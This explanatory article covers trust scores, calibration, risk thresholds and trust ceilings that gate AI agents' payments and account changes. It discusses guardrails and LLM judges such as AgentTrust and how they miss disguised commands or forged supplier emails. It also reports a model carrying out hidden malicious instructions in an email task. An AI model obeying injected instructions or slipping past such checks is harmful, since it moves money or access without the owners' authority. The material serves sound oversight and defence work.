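# Trust scores for AI outputs, and trust ceilings for irreversible and financial actions

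## Scores, thresholds and ceilings: the basic ideas

A trust score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how far people can rely on one output of an AI system. Such scores became more necessary with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves. Agents send messages, change records and move money, often without anyone reading each step before it takes effect. A trust ceiling is an upper limit on the score, or on what the score can be used to authorise, for a whole kind of action, such as bank transfers or changes to account access. The score varies from request to request, but people set the ceiling beforehand, and it stays the same however good a particular request looks.

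### Three requests with one score

A small company uses an agent to handle its payments. Three requests arrive by email. A long-time customer wants a $40 refund. A supplier sends an invoice for $10,000, says it has changed banks and gives a new account number. The third email asks the agent to give a new user access to the company's account. Three language models check each request against the invoices, the customer records and the email. All three models approve every request, and each request gets a combined score of 0.98.

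If a score of 0.98 is accurate, two in a hundred requests with that score are wrong. For $40 refunds, that error rate costs 80 cents per refund, which is less than paying a person to check each one. For $10,000 payments, it costs $200 per payment, which is much more than the cost of a phone call to check. (A later section derives the rule for turning a possible loss into a required confidence.) The access request has no dollar amount, so its expected loss can't be calculated this way. The new user might pay himself, edit the list of suppliers, or wait three months and then do either. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a guardrail that checks an agent's actions one at a time, lists granting a lasting login credential alongside deleting a file system among the harms a single action can do.

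The three also differ in what the company can take back. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only in part, late, or with great difficulty or expense. Payments are often irreversible. The receiver of an instant payment can use the money almost at once, as the Federal Reserve notes in describing its FedNow service. In the United States, a team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) asks banks to freeze fraudulent domestic transfers. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports losses of about $833 million in the team's 3,574 incidents of 2025, of which banks froze about $507 million, or 61%. Frozen money has not yet been returned, and the figures cover only cases that reached the team, so a company that expects to recover 61% of its losses is probably too optimistic. If the company grants the access request, it can remove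 the user later, but that doesn't undo anything the user has done in the meantime.

The 0.98 in the supplier's case is also open to doubt. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* warns that fake vendor emails about changed payment details are a common scam. They belong to a wider group of frauds in which criminals take over or imitate a business email account to redirect transfers. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) lists 305,033 reported incidents of these frauds and about $55.5 billion in exposed losses between October 2013 and December 2023. A good forgery has the right invoice number, amount and tone. Three models that read the same forged email can all make the same mistake, called a *shared error*, and their agreement then adds little evidence that they are right.

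People do this too. In a fraud scenario that U.S. Bank publishes for its customers, an employee prepares a wire on instructions that appear to come from the chief executive, and a second approver also approves it. By the time the bank tries to recall the wire, the money has been moved elsewhere. From here on, *review* therefore means a further check before execution, usually by a person, that does not rely on the same models and the same evidence. To review a supplier's email in this sense, a colleague would have to do more than reread it, such as calling the supplier on a number already on file.

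### What the number measures

A *trust score* is a number attached to one output or proposed action, meant to track how likely it is to be correct and authorised. When an agent takes many small steps, "correct" could refer to each step or to the final outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the confidence at each step should approximate the probability that the whole task finally succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. A long task has many valid routes, so "the correct step" has no clear meaning, but the final outcome does. The choice matters in the supplier example because an agent can copy the new account number correctly from the email into the bank's form and still send the money to a thief.

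A score can serve as a probability only if it has the property of *calibration*: outputs scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and so on for every score. With *Y* = 1 for a right outcome and *s* for the score,

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid s=p)=p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the score takes.}$$

The same word also covers the work of achieving this.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant score, equal to the overall share of right cases, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell right cases from wrong ones. If 98% of the requests that reach the payments agent are legitimate, a checker that scores every request 0.98 is calibrated, but it produces the same result as that morning.

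A subtler version is more worrying. Imagine 1,000 past requests that all scored 0.98, of which 980 were right. The 1,000 included 990 small refunds, with 15 errors, and 10 payments to changed bank accounts, with 5 errors. The score is calibrated over all the requests, but only half of the payments to changed accounts were right, and nobody would notice without counting them separately.

A trust score also differs from a rating of a whole model, agent or vendor, though the two can look alike on a dashboard. Sharif's internet-draft on agent payments, for example, uses trust levels for agents. Such a rating summarises a track record or credentials. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains that this is not enough because a permission system settles who can do what once, at set-up, while the same agent can be accurate on Monday and hallucinate on Tuesday after a changed prompt or a model update.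 Even an agent that never changes handles some cases better than others, and a vendor's 99% average doesn't show whether a particular email is a forgery.

The rating can still help a company decide whether to use the agent at all and how much weight to give its scores. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes much the same distinctions. It treats profiling a system's behaviour, verifying a specific output, and deciding whether to let that output have real consequences as separate tasks.

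### Correct and authorised

Suppose the new user in the access request is a real bookkeeper, hired last week, and the email really came from her manager. Every fact the models checked is true, but adding her is still wrong if only the owner may add users to the account.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use "misclosure" for this kind of failure, in which an output would pass a test of competence but nobody with the proper standing can ratify it. They require that the agent has understood the request, relies on admissible evidence, follows a permitted procedure and acts under somebody's authority. The same text can meet all four conditions as a draft but fail as a sent message. Steps that are permitted individually can also be forbidden in combination. For example, a company may let the same person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for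 one payment. A model that examines only the approval step cannot catch this violation.

The probability that an action is both correct and authorised can never exceed the smaller of the two probabilities. If there is a 0.98 chance that the access request is genuine but only a 0.7 chance that its sender had the right to make it, the score should be at most 0.7. Three models that check the facts but not the company's rules can be very confident that the request is genuine without having assessed whether it is authorised.

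Proof of identity does not show that a person approved the transaction an agent is about to make. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who passes a face scan and approves an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address, neither of which she approved. Tsipursky proposes binding each approval to the exact terms on the screen, giving it a time limit, and voiding it if the amount, destination or payment instructions change materially.

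Banks and courts use "authorised" in yet another sense. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a commercial payment order in the US generally binds the customer, even if it was unauthorised, as long as the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith. An agent with valid credentials can therefore send the $10,000 and bind the company to a payment that nobody there wanted. Below, "authorised" means authorised by the company under its own rules.

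### Thresholds and risk classes

A *threshold* is the lowest trust score at which an action of a given class may proceed without review. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, describes the usual rule, which is to automate decisions that score at or above the threshold and defer the rest. The company applies this rule outside the model, after the model has produced its answer. *GLiDE* distinguishes the rule from a model's own "I don't know", which the model learns to give in training, though a company can use both.

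Two quantities describe how a threshold *t* performs. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system handles without review, and the error rate that matters is the one among those cases:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{\text{cases scored at least } t}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{error rate}(t)=\frac{\text{wrong cases scored at least } t}{\text{cases scored at least } t}.$$

Suppose the agent receives 200 requests in a month and 170 of them reach a threshold of 0.95. Coverage is 85%, and the owner looks at the other 30 requests. If two of the 170 are wrong, the error rate is about 1.2%. If the company raises the threshold to 0.99 and only 120 requests reach it, coverage falls to 60% and the owner has 80 requests to look at. Whether the error rate also falls depends on whether higher scores go with fewer mistakes. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*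 (2026) also applies this definition of coverage to medical texts.

Low coverage takes up the owner's time and can also make her reviews less careful. AWS warns against sending every agent action to a person regardless of risk, because tired reviewers start to approve by reflex. A single threshold strict enough for the $10,000 payment would send the owner so many refunds to review that she would probably spend only a couple of seconds on the one email that needed her attention.

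So the company groups actions with similar possible losses into *risk classes*, each with one threshold and one ceiling. Armesto and Kolb define the threshold as a function of severity that never decreases, so a worse possible harm requires at least as much confidence. Payments executives describe a similar practice in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, where the size of a payment, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information help determine when a person steps in.

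The agent must not classify its own actions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) holds that accountable people have to decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review and which nobody may delegate, and that the agent works within the policy they set. In the supplier example, the class should depend on whether the account number differs from the one on file, which the payment system can look up. If it depended on the agent's summary, "routine supplier payment", a forged email that fooled the agent would also determine which rules apply to the payment.

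### Ceilings and the decision path

A *trust ceiling* is the highest trust score that a class of action can receive, however high the raw score and however many models agree. The idea goes by several names. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, call their version "bounded action authority" and propose it for agents that issue refunds or modify accounts. The agent may act alone only if the consequence of the action, measured in money or on a severity scale, stays within a fixed limit. They insist that this limit be separate from any confidence threshold, since an agent can be very confident and still misread what a customer wanted. Their limit applies to the action's consequence and a trust ceiling applies to the score, but the agent's confidence cannot raise either one.

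Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, add that a good record may widen what an agent is allowed to do inside the boundary, but only a new grant from the user can move the boundary. A later section explains why anyone would want a limit that ignores good evidence.

The agent proposes an action. The company's rules assign it to a risk class *k*, which fixes a ceiling *c* and a threshold *t*. The models check the action and produce a raw score *s*. The system takes the lower of score and ceiling and compares it with the threshold:

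$$\text{execute without review if } \min(s, c_k) \ge t_k; \quad \text{otherwise send to review.}$$

The table below shows the results for the morning's requests under invented but plausible settings. It also includes a $10,000 payment to a supplier whose bank details have not changed.

| Proposed action | Raw score | Ceiling | Lower of the two | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund, known customer | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Execute |
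| $10,000 to supplier, bank details unchanged | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.995 | Review |
| $10,000 to supplier, bank details changed | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.995 | Review |
| Account access for a new user | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.999 | Review |

Both supplier payments go to review, but for different reasons. The payment with unchanged details scored too low, and would go through at 0.997. The payment with changed details would go to review at any score, because the lower of score and ceiling is at most 0.95 and the threshold is 0.995. Even a raw score of 0.9999 and approval from a fourth model would not change the result. Whenever the ceiling for a class of actions is below the threshold, every action in that class goes to review. The payment with changed details can still leave the same day if the supplier confirms the new account by phone.

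Under the formula, when a class has a single threshold, a ceiling below it sends every output to review, and a ceiling at or above it has no effect. The ceiling's exact value therefore matters only when somebody moves the threshold. Suppose the company recalculates its thresholds at the end of the year and the one for changed bank details drops to 0.94. The ceiling of 0.95 no longer blocks anything, and payments to new accounts start going out without a phone call, although nobody decided that they should.

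A company that wants a person to see every such payment should therefore make that a separate rule, or check after every recalculation that the ceiling is still below the threshold. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) uses this kind of separation, applying hard rules and a risk limit before the agent chooses an action. The agent chooses only among the actions that remain, so it never weighs the usefulness of a forbidden one.

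## How a trust score is computed

The three models in the payments example gave each request a combined score of 0.98, but that number doesn't show how they computed it. A score can come from the internal probabilities of the model that wrote the answer, asking that model for a number, comparing several of its answers, a second model, or the company's own records. Most of these methods measure how confident a model is in its answer, and a model can be fully confident that it should make a fraudulent payment.

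### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it picked gives the probability of the whole answer. For a prompt *q* and an answer of *n* tokens,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

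Using the model's probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated them, but providers of commercial models don't always give them to customers.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. Five tokens at 0.95 each give 0.77 and twenty give 0.36, even though each token is just as probable in the longer answer. The usual correction is to take the *n*-th root, which gives 0.95 in both cases. But this is a kind of average, so it can hide a single doubtful token. If the agent writes a payment instruction of twenty tokens, with nineteen at 0.99 and one digit of the account number at 0.30, the corrected score is still 0.93, even though the $10,000 may go to the wrong account.

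Likelihood can also understate a model's confidence when the same answer can be worded in several ways. "Approve the payment" and "Yes, pay it" mean the same thing, but the model has to divide its probability between them. If it gives 0.50 to one and 0.45 to the other, each looks uncertain, although 95% of the probability is on paying. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this as confusing linguistic variation with real uncertainty about meaning. It adds that a likelihood can't distinguish a case that is inherently unclear from one the model has learned too little about. A reviewer would want to know which it is, because the first calls for more information from the supplier and the second for a better checker.

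Restricting the answer to one word, "approve" or "reject", removes most of the problems with length and wording, so the probability of "approve" becomes a usable raw score. However, the model can give "approve" a high probability even if the supplier did not send the email.

### Confidence stated in words

Another method is to ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, including those that don't reveal token probabilities. However, the model generates this number as text, like the rest of the answer, so it may not match any probability inside the model. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) lists Kadavath and colleagues among the earlier researchers who explored this method, and credits Xiong and colleagues with showing that stated confidence is systematically too high.

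A model's confidence score depends on how the prompt asks for it. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses three prompts as baselines. The first asks for an answer and a confidence score together, which is easy to read, but the model may consider only the answer it already favours. The second asks for two candidate answers with a probability each. The third asks for probabilities over all the candidates that add up to 1, with "None of the above" as an option on open questions. Given the supplier's email, a model might reply "genuine 0.98" to the first prompt and "genuine 0.75, forged 0.20, none of the above 0.05" to the third (these numbers are invented). The third reply includes the possibility of forgery, but 0.20 may not be the right probability for it.

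Tools can make an agent's stated confidence less accurate. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that the miscalibration of tool-using agents depends on the type of tool. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that tools that fetch evidence make agents overconfident, while tools that verify something can reduce the error. In the payments example, the agent could search the mailbox, find two earlier messages from the same forger, and treat them as support. Looking up the account number in the supplier file would have given it contrary evidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* proposes further training that rewards the agent for both accuracy and calibration. A small company that rents its model probably can't do that, but it can choose which tools the agent has to use before it states its confidence.

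### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

If a model makes up an answer, it may well make up a different one next time. Sampling methods therefore ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers vary. SelfCheckGPT, an early method of this kind, needs only the text of the answers.

Comparing the texts directly would bring back the problem of wording. Kuhn and colleagues therefore introduced *semantic entropy*, which first groups the answers by meaning. A separate language model compares two answers and tests whether each one implies the other. Only if the implication holds in both directions do they go into the same group. "Pay the invoice to the new account" implies "pay the invoice", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these two stay apart. With *K* groups and a share *p* of the samples in each, the entropy is

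$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k .$$

Suppose the company asks its model ten times what to do about the supplier's $10,000 invoice. Seven answers say to pay the new account, two say to pay the account on file, and one says to hold the payment until somebody has called the supplier. No two answers use the same words, so a comparison of texts would find ten different answers and an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, which is the maximum for ten samples. Grouping by meaning gives

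$$H=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80 .$$

Ten answers with one meaning would have an entropy of 0. Entropy measures disagreement, so a lower value is better, and it still has to be converted into a trust score. Dividing the entropy by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.65 here. Using the share of answers in the largest group instead gives 0.70. Neither score is a calibrated probability, and the next section covers that conversion.

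The method takes a lot of computation. Ten samples require ten runs of the model, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 more tests. For a proposed action, checking whether the payee, amount and account number match exactly across the ten proposals is stricter and takes less computation. A model that compares meanings might miss a one-digit difference between two account numbers, which an exact comparison would catch.

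Semantic entropy often does better than the simpler scores at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a better score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) reports 0.88 for its own variant of semantic entropy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, against 0.65 for a score based on token probabilities. But the advantage can shrink on other tasks. In tests of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports up to 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.60 for stated confidence, but 0.54 and 0.47 on another benchmark. A company can't assume that a method that ranks trivia answers well will do the same for supplier emails.

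Sampling also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the forged email is convincing enough, the model's answer in all ten samples is to pay the new account, so the entropy is 0 and the payment gets the best possible score.

### Classifiers trained on internal activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. These may carry information about how reliable an answer is that doesn't show in the wording. To use it, researchers run the model on many past cases with known outcomes, record the activations at some fixed point, such as the last token of each answer, and train a small classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the simplest version, with **h** for the recorded activations,

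$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. The score lies between 0 and 1 and needs only one run of the model.

To use such a classifier, the payments company would need access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models generally don't give. The classifier's weights fit only one version of one model, so the company would have to retrain it after each model update. The company may also have records of thousands of routine refunds but only a handful of forged bank changes. A classifier trained on these records could look excellent just by learning what an ordinary refund looks like. Even with better data, it couldn't detect a forged email that produces the same activations as a real one.

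### A second model as judge

A *judge* is a model that assesses an output or a proposed action, given some context and instructions. The first version of *AgentTrust*, the guardrail mentioned earlier, includes an optional judge. Its prompt covers data exposure, system impact, credential risk, whether the action goes beyond the task, and how easily someone could reverse it. The judge returns a verdict, a short reason and a confidence between 0 and 1. This confidence is also a number that a model states in words, so it has the same weaknesses as a model's stated confidence in its own output.

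The score also depends heavily on the instructions given to the judge model, so knowing which model checked an output tells you little unless you also know the prompt. *AgentTrust* tested DeepSeek-V3, an open model, as a judge on the same 300 agent actions with two different set-ups. With a short safety prompt, it wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless actions. Inside NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA framework originally meant for chatbots, it wrongly flagged 96.2% of them.

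A judge can catch the first model's mistakes, such as a wrong amount or a skipped instruction. But a judge that relies on the same forged email as the first model can make the same error. A later section covers how much a second or third model adds in that case.

### Rules and checks against records

Before it pays the supplier, the company's software can check whether the payee is in the supplier file, whether the account number matches the one on file, whether there is an open invoice for that amount, and whether anyone has already paid it. Each check returns yes or no, and always gives the same answer for the same input. Checks like these are also fast. *AgentTrust* reports a median time of 1.72 milliseconds for the rules in its tests, compared with about 1.3 seconds for the DeepSeek judge.

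Comparing account numbers exposes the forged email because the supplier file existed before the email arrived and the forger didn't write it. It is the only method so far that uses evidence from outside the message. But it also flags every honest change of bank, so it can detect a change but can't determine whether the change is genuine. It also fails if the thief can edit the file, which is one reason the request for account access is so dangerous.

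A check also needs a record to check against. *AgentTrust* failed to recognise software packages with deceptive, slightly misspelled names because it had no register of the real names. Similarly, a rule can't flag "Acme Supplys" as a misspelling of "Acme Supplies" unless the company has a list of its suppliers. Text rules that look for fixed strings are also easy to evade, so *AgentTrust* first rewrites disguised commands into a standard form. Without this step, the share of dangerous actions it missed rose from 6.4% to 15.7% on a set of 630 actions that included many disguised ones.

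To turn a set of yes-or-no answers into a trust score, the company could look up past payments with the same pattern of answers and use the share that turned out to be right. For rare patterns, it would have very few cases to count.

### From single steps to a whole task

The agent doesn't pay an invoice in one move. It reads the email, identifies the supplier, finds the invoice, compares the amounts, takes down the account number, fills in the bank's form, and so on. Suppose there are ten steps and each has a score of 0.99. The probability that all ten are right is

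$$P(\text{all right})=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_{10}\mid A_1,\dots,A_9),$$

where *A* with a number stands for "this step is right". If errors at different steps are independent, the earlier steps make no difference to the later ones and the formula reduces to a plain product, 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Almost one task in ten goes wrong although each step fails only once in a hundred times. With fifty steps the result is 0.61.

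Errors are often not independent. If the agent picks the wrong supplier, it will probably pick the wrong invoice and account as well. Such errors are concentrated in fewer tasks, so more tasks have no errors. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time, all ten will be right in between 90% and 99% of tasks, however the errors are related. Sharma and Shah (2026), who propose an architecture for governing agents in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, warn that multiplying the step scores can give a result that is unrealistically low or too confident, depending on how the steps are related. They recommend keeping each step's score and combining the scores in a way that suits the task.

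Retries further complicate the score because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out, a failed step doesn't determine whether the task fails when an agent can repeat the call or change its plan. If the invoice lookup times out and the agent tries again, the timeout does no harm, and a product that counts it as an error sets the score too low. But a retry can't correct the last step, because once the bank has sent the money, a second attempt can only send more.

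*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines the confidence values of the steps in three ways: the last value, the lowest value, and the average. The table compares these with the product of all the values for a ten-step example. Nine steps have a confidence of 0.99, and the sixth, where the agent accepts the change of bank details as genuine, has 0.60.

| Way of combining | Score for the task | Effect |
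|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.99 | Ignores the weak step completely |
| Average | 0.95 | Dilutes the weak step, and more so in longer tasks |
| Lowest step | 0.60 | Keeps the weak step but ignores the number of steps |
| Product | 0.55 | Counts every step, but assumes independent errors |

The average is the worst method for payments among those that use every step, because an agent could raise its score by adding easy steps. Using the lowest step score is a sensible, cautious choice for short tasks, but it misses how small risks add up, so ten steps at 0.99 get the same score as one.

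*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* describes two other recent methods designed to learn how uncertainty spreads. SAUP gives each step a weight that depends on the situation, and UProp separates the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. In the supplier example, there may be no uncertainty about how to fill in the bank's form, while all of the uncertainty about the account number comes from the email the agent read five steps earlier. UProp would still count that inherited uncertainty when the agent fills in the form.

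*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) differs most from the simple formulas. It computes one calibrated score from features of the confidence record for a whole run, such as uncertainty in the first steps, sudden changes between steps and instability within a step. This could catch a run in which confidence dips halfway and then recovers for no good reason. But the method has to be trained on complete runs that someone has labeled as successes or failures, and each run takes model calls, tool calls and a person's time. A company with 200 requests a month would wait a long time to collect enough failures.

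It is hard to say which family of methods works best for agents. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (August 2026) compares scores based on probabilities, on sampling and on the model's own reflection, and notes that no earlier work had compared them under matched conditions across a range of agents and datasets. Most published advantages therefore come from tests on single questions, or from authors testing their own method.

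### AgentTrust: fixed numbers for patterns of evidence

The first version of *AgentTrust*, from May 2026, describes an actual guardrail that looks for 42 risk patterns in each command or request and applies 170 rules. The guardrail also keeps a history of the session to recognise seven kinds of dangerous sequence, such as reading a secret file, encoding it and sending it out. It then returns a verdict (allow, warn, block or review) and a confidence score that depends only on which checks fired.

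| What fired | Confidence |
|---|---|
| An alert for a dangerous sequence | 0.97 |
| Both a risk pattern and a rule | 0.95 |
| Either a risk pattern or a rule, but not both | 0.80 |
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| The checker itself failed (verdict: review) | 0.30 |

The number represents confidence in the verdict, and a high value usually accompanies an unfavorable verdict. A harmless action that triggers nothing gets the verdict "allow" with a confidence of 0.60, while a command that matches both a pattern and a blocking rule gets "block" with 0.95. If the payments company used these numbers alone in its decision rule, with a threshold of 0.90 for small refunds, the clean refund would go to review and the refund that looked like theft would go through, so the company has to read the number together with the verdict.

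Even then, the score isn't a probability. The author chose the constants so that stronger evidence gets a higher value. The paper measures accuracy, error rates and speed, but not calibration, and its results suggest that the values are inaccurate as probabilities. On its 300 test actions, the reported error rates imply that about 130 harmless actions correctly got "allow" and at most 12 others got it wrongly. So at least 91% of the "allow" verdicts were right, although a clean "allow" scores 0.60. The value of 0.97 has even less evidence to support it, because the tests presented each action on its own. The detector for dangerous sequences therefore had nothing to detect, and switching it off changed no result.

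The ranking of evidence is still useful because an operator with twenty blocked actions to review can start with the ones at 0.80, where the evidence is thinner.

### AgentTrust v2: a judge with a cut-off

In another configuration of the first version, DeepSeek-V3 judged every action that the rules hadn't blocked, and the system used the more severe of the two verdicts. Adding this judge reduced missed dangerous actions from 5.4% to 0.8%, but it raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0% and lowered overall accuracy from 95% to 88%.

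*AgentTrust* v2, from June 2026, begins by explaining the limits of rules. A rule can look for a fixed sign of danger, such as a command that deletes everything, but some dangerous actions look just like harmless ones. For example, the same command can send routine usage statistics or stolen passwords, with only the destination and content differing. To test whether more rules would help, the author wrote an extra set for cloud systems and tried them on 189 new actions. Accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but stayed at 29% for database actions. The three strongest AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored between 83.6% and 85.2% on the full set.

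In v2, the judge's verdict therefore counts, but only if its stated confidence is high enough. With *q* for that confidence and τ for a cut-off that belongs to the judge's model family, the rule for familiar kinds of traffic is

$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{judge's verdict} & \text{if it is stricter than the rules' verdict and } q\ge\tau,\\ \text{rules' verdict} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

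The cut-off, unlike a threshold, only determines which verdict to use. On the set of 630 actions, a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut missed dangerous actions from 6.1% to 0.9%, while false alarms stayed at 2.1%. The cut-off can't account for all of the improvement over the first version, because the judge also uses a newer, stronger model.

The cut-off differs between providers because the same stated number means different things from different models. On those 630 actions, with each model used alone, GPT-5.5 raised false alarms on 19.7% of the harmless ones and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.1%. The author found that GPT-5.5 needs a stricter cut-off, set all the cut-offs by hand, and lists this as a limitation. A company that switches models would have to reset its cut-off, because keeping it at 0.9, for example, could let through many more false alarms or far fewer justified ones.

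Among the 189 new actions, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 22.4% of the harmless ones, so v2 relies mainly on the judge instead of the rules for unfamiliar traffic. This makes sense, but it requires someone to know which traffic is unfamiliar, and a new scam that imitates an ordinary invoice will look familiar.

The v2 paper illustrates a harder limit with a command that reads a stored password. An engineer might run it to fix a fault, and a thief might run the identical command to steal. A judge that sees only the command can't tell these uses apart any better than a rule can. It needs context, and in the supplier case, most of the context is the forged email.

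Past decisions also help less than one might hope. Verdicts stored and reused for similar actions were right only about 58% of the time on actions whose danger depends on intent, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict. If the payments agent has approved forty invoices that look like today's, that is weak evidence that today's is genuine, because a good forger starts from a real invoice. All of these tests used prepared sets of computer commands and cloud operations, so the percentages don't carry over to payments.

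### Composite scores and separate components

Both versions of *AgentTrust* assess one action before it happens. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) rates whole models, using records of finished tasks. Ten modules grade each record from 0 to 100 on points such as planning, choice of tools, faithfulness to tool outputs, and security. The weighted average of the ten grades is the task's "Composite Trust Score", and the model's score is the average over nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95.1 and GPT-5 scored 80.6.

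GPT-5 scored 80.6 overall, with 90 or more on seven of the nine tasks and 30 on the other two, one of which involved an email with hidden malicious instructions. For an agent that reads supplier emails, the 30 on that task matters far more than the 80.6. The ranking is also unreliable because each model did each task only once, the weights are uncalibrated defaults, and Claude Sonnet 5, which came first, was also the judge.

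Averaging is just as risky within a task. Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent with 0 for security and 100 for everything else would average 92. To prevent this, Nag and colleagues cap the composite at 30 if security, faithfulness to tools or consistency of execution scores below 30. Unlike a trust ceiling, this cap applies only when a grade is bad. It doesn't cover the module that checks whether an attacker has altered the user's instructions, so an agent that scores 0 there can still get a composite of 85.

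Something like this may have happened in the published results. Claude Sonnet 5 got a composite of 91 on the email task, but the framework's separate behaviour classification labelled the same run "unsafe compliance", meaning that the model carried out a malicious instruction. The label could be wrong, since both leading models also got it on a travel-planning task that contained no attack, but someone who saw only the 91 would have had no reason to check.

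Sharma and Shah propose a different formula, a weighted geometric mean, which raises each component to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A weak component lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, if a payment has four equally weighted components, three at 0.99 and one at 0.20, the ordinary average is 0.79 and the geometric mean is 0.66. The geometric mean is better, but it is still too high if the components are the probabilities that the email is genuine, the sender is entitled to make the request, the amount is right and the account belongs to the supplier. The payment has to meet all four conditions, so, as with "correct and authorised" earlier, the score should be no higher than the lowest probability, 0.20.

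The more useful part of their proposal, which they haven't tested, is that the system stores each component with its evidence and can issue a warning when any component falls below a set level, whatever the combined score. Like the policy algebra described earlier, the system also applies hard conditions, such as authorisation, before it ranks options. In the payments example, the record for the supplier's request would contain "invoice matches: 0.99" and "account number matches file: no" as separate entries, so the owner would know what to ask when she calls the supplier.

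## How a score is checked and turned into a probability

Few of the raw scores described so far are probabilities. To find out whether a score can serve as one, a company compares it with the known outcomes of past requests. The company has to check both whether the score ranks requests that went right above those that went wrong and whether it matches how often requests go wrong, because a score can do the first well and the second badly.

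### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, the measure of ranking used earlier, counts a tie as half. With *s*⁺ for the score of a random right request and *s*⁻ for that of a random wrong one,

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(s^+=s^-).$$

Suppose 90 legitimate past requests all scored 0.99 and 10 fraudulent ones all scored 0.97. The AUROC is 1, the best possible value, and a threshold of 0.98 would have stopped every fraud. But if 0.97 were a true probability that a request was legitimate, only 3% of requests with that score would be fraudulent, and here all of them were. A company that treated the scores as probabilities and set its threshold at 0.95 to allow a 5% error rate would have paid all 10 fraudulent requests.

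Real models can show a milder form of this. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then give a probability for each. The probabilities were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it settled.

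### Four measures on the same requests

The table groups 400 past requests by score. All the data in this and the next three tables are invented.

| Score | Requests | Average score | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.70 | 20 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 50 | 0.86 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 300 | 0.97 | 282 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

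The AUROC, with every request given its group's average score, is 0.71.

A *reliability diagram* plots the share right against the average score. For each group *B*, with *y* = 1 for a right request and 0 for a wrong one, it has a point with the coordinates

$$\text{conf}(B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}s_i,\qquad \text{acc}(B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}y_i .$$

If a score is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. All four points here lie below it, so the score is overconfident throughout. The diagram doesn't show how many requests are in each group, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, so a point from 20 requests looks as reliable as one from 300.

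The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, averages the gaps and weights each by the size of its group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

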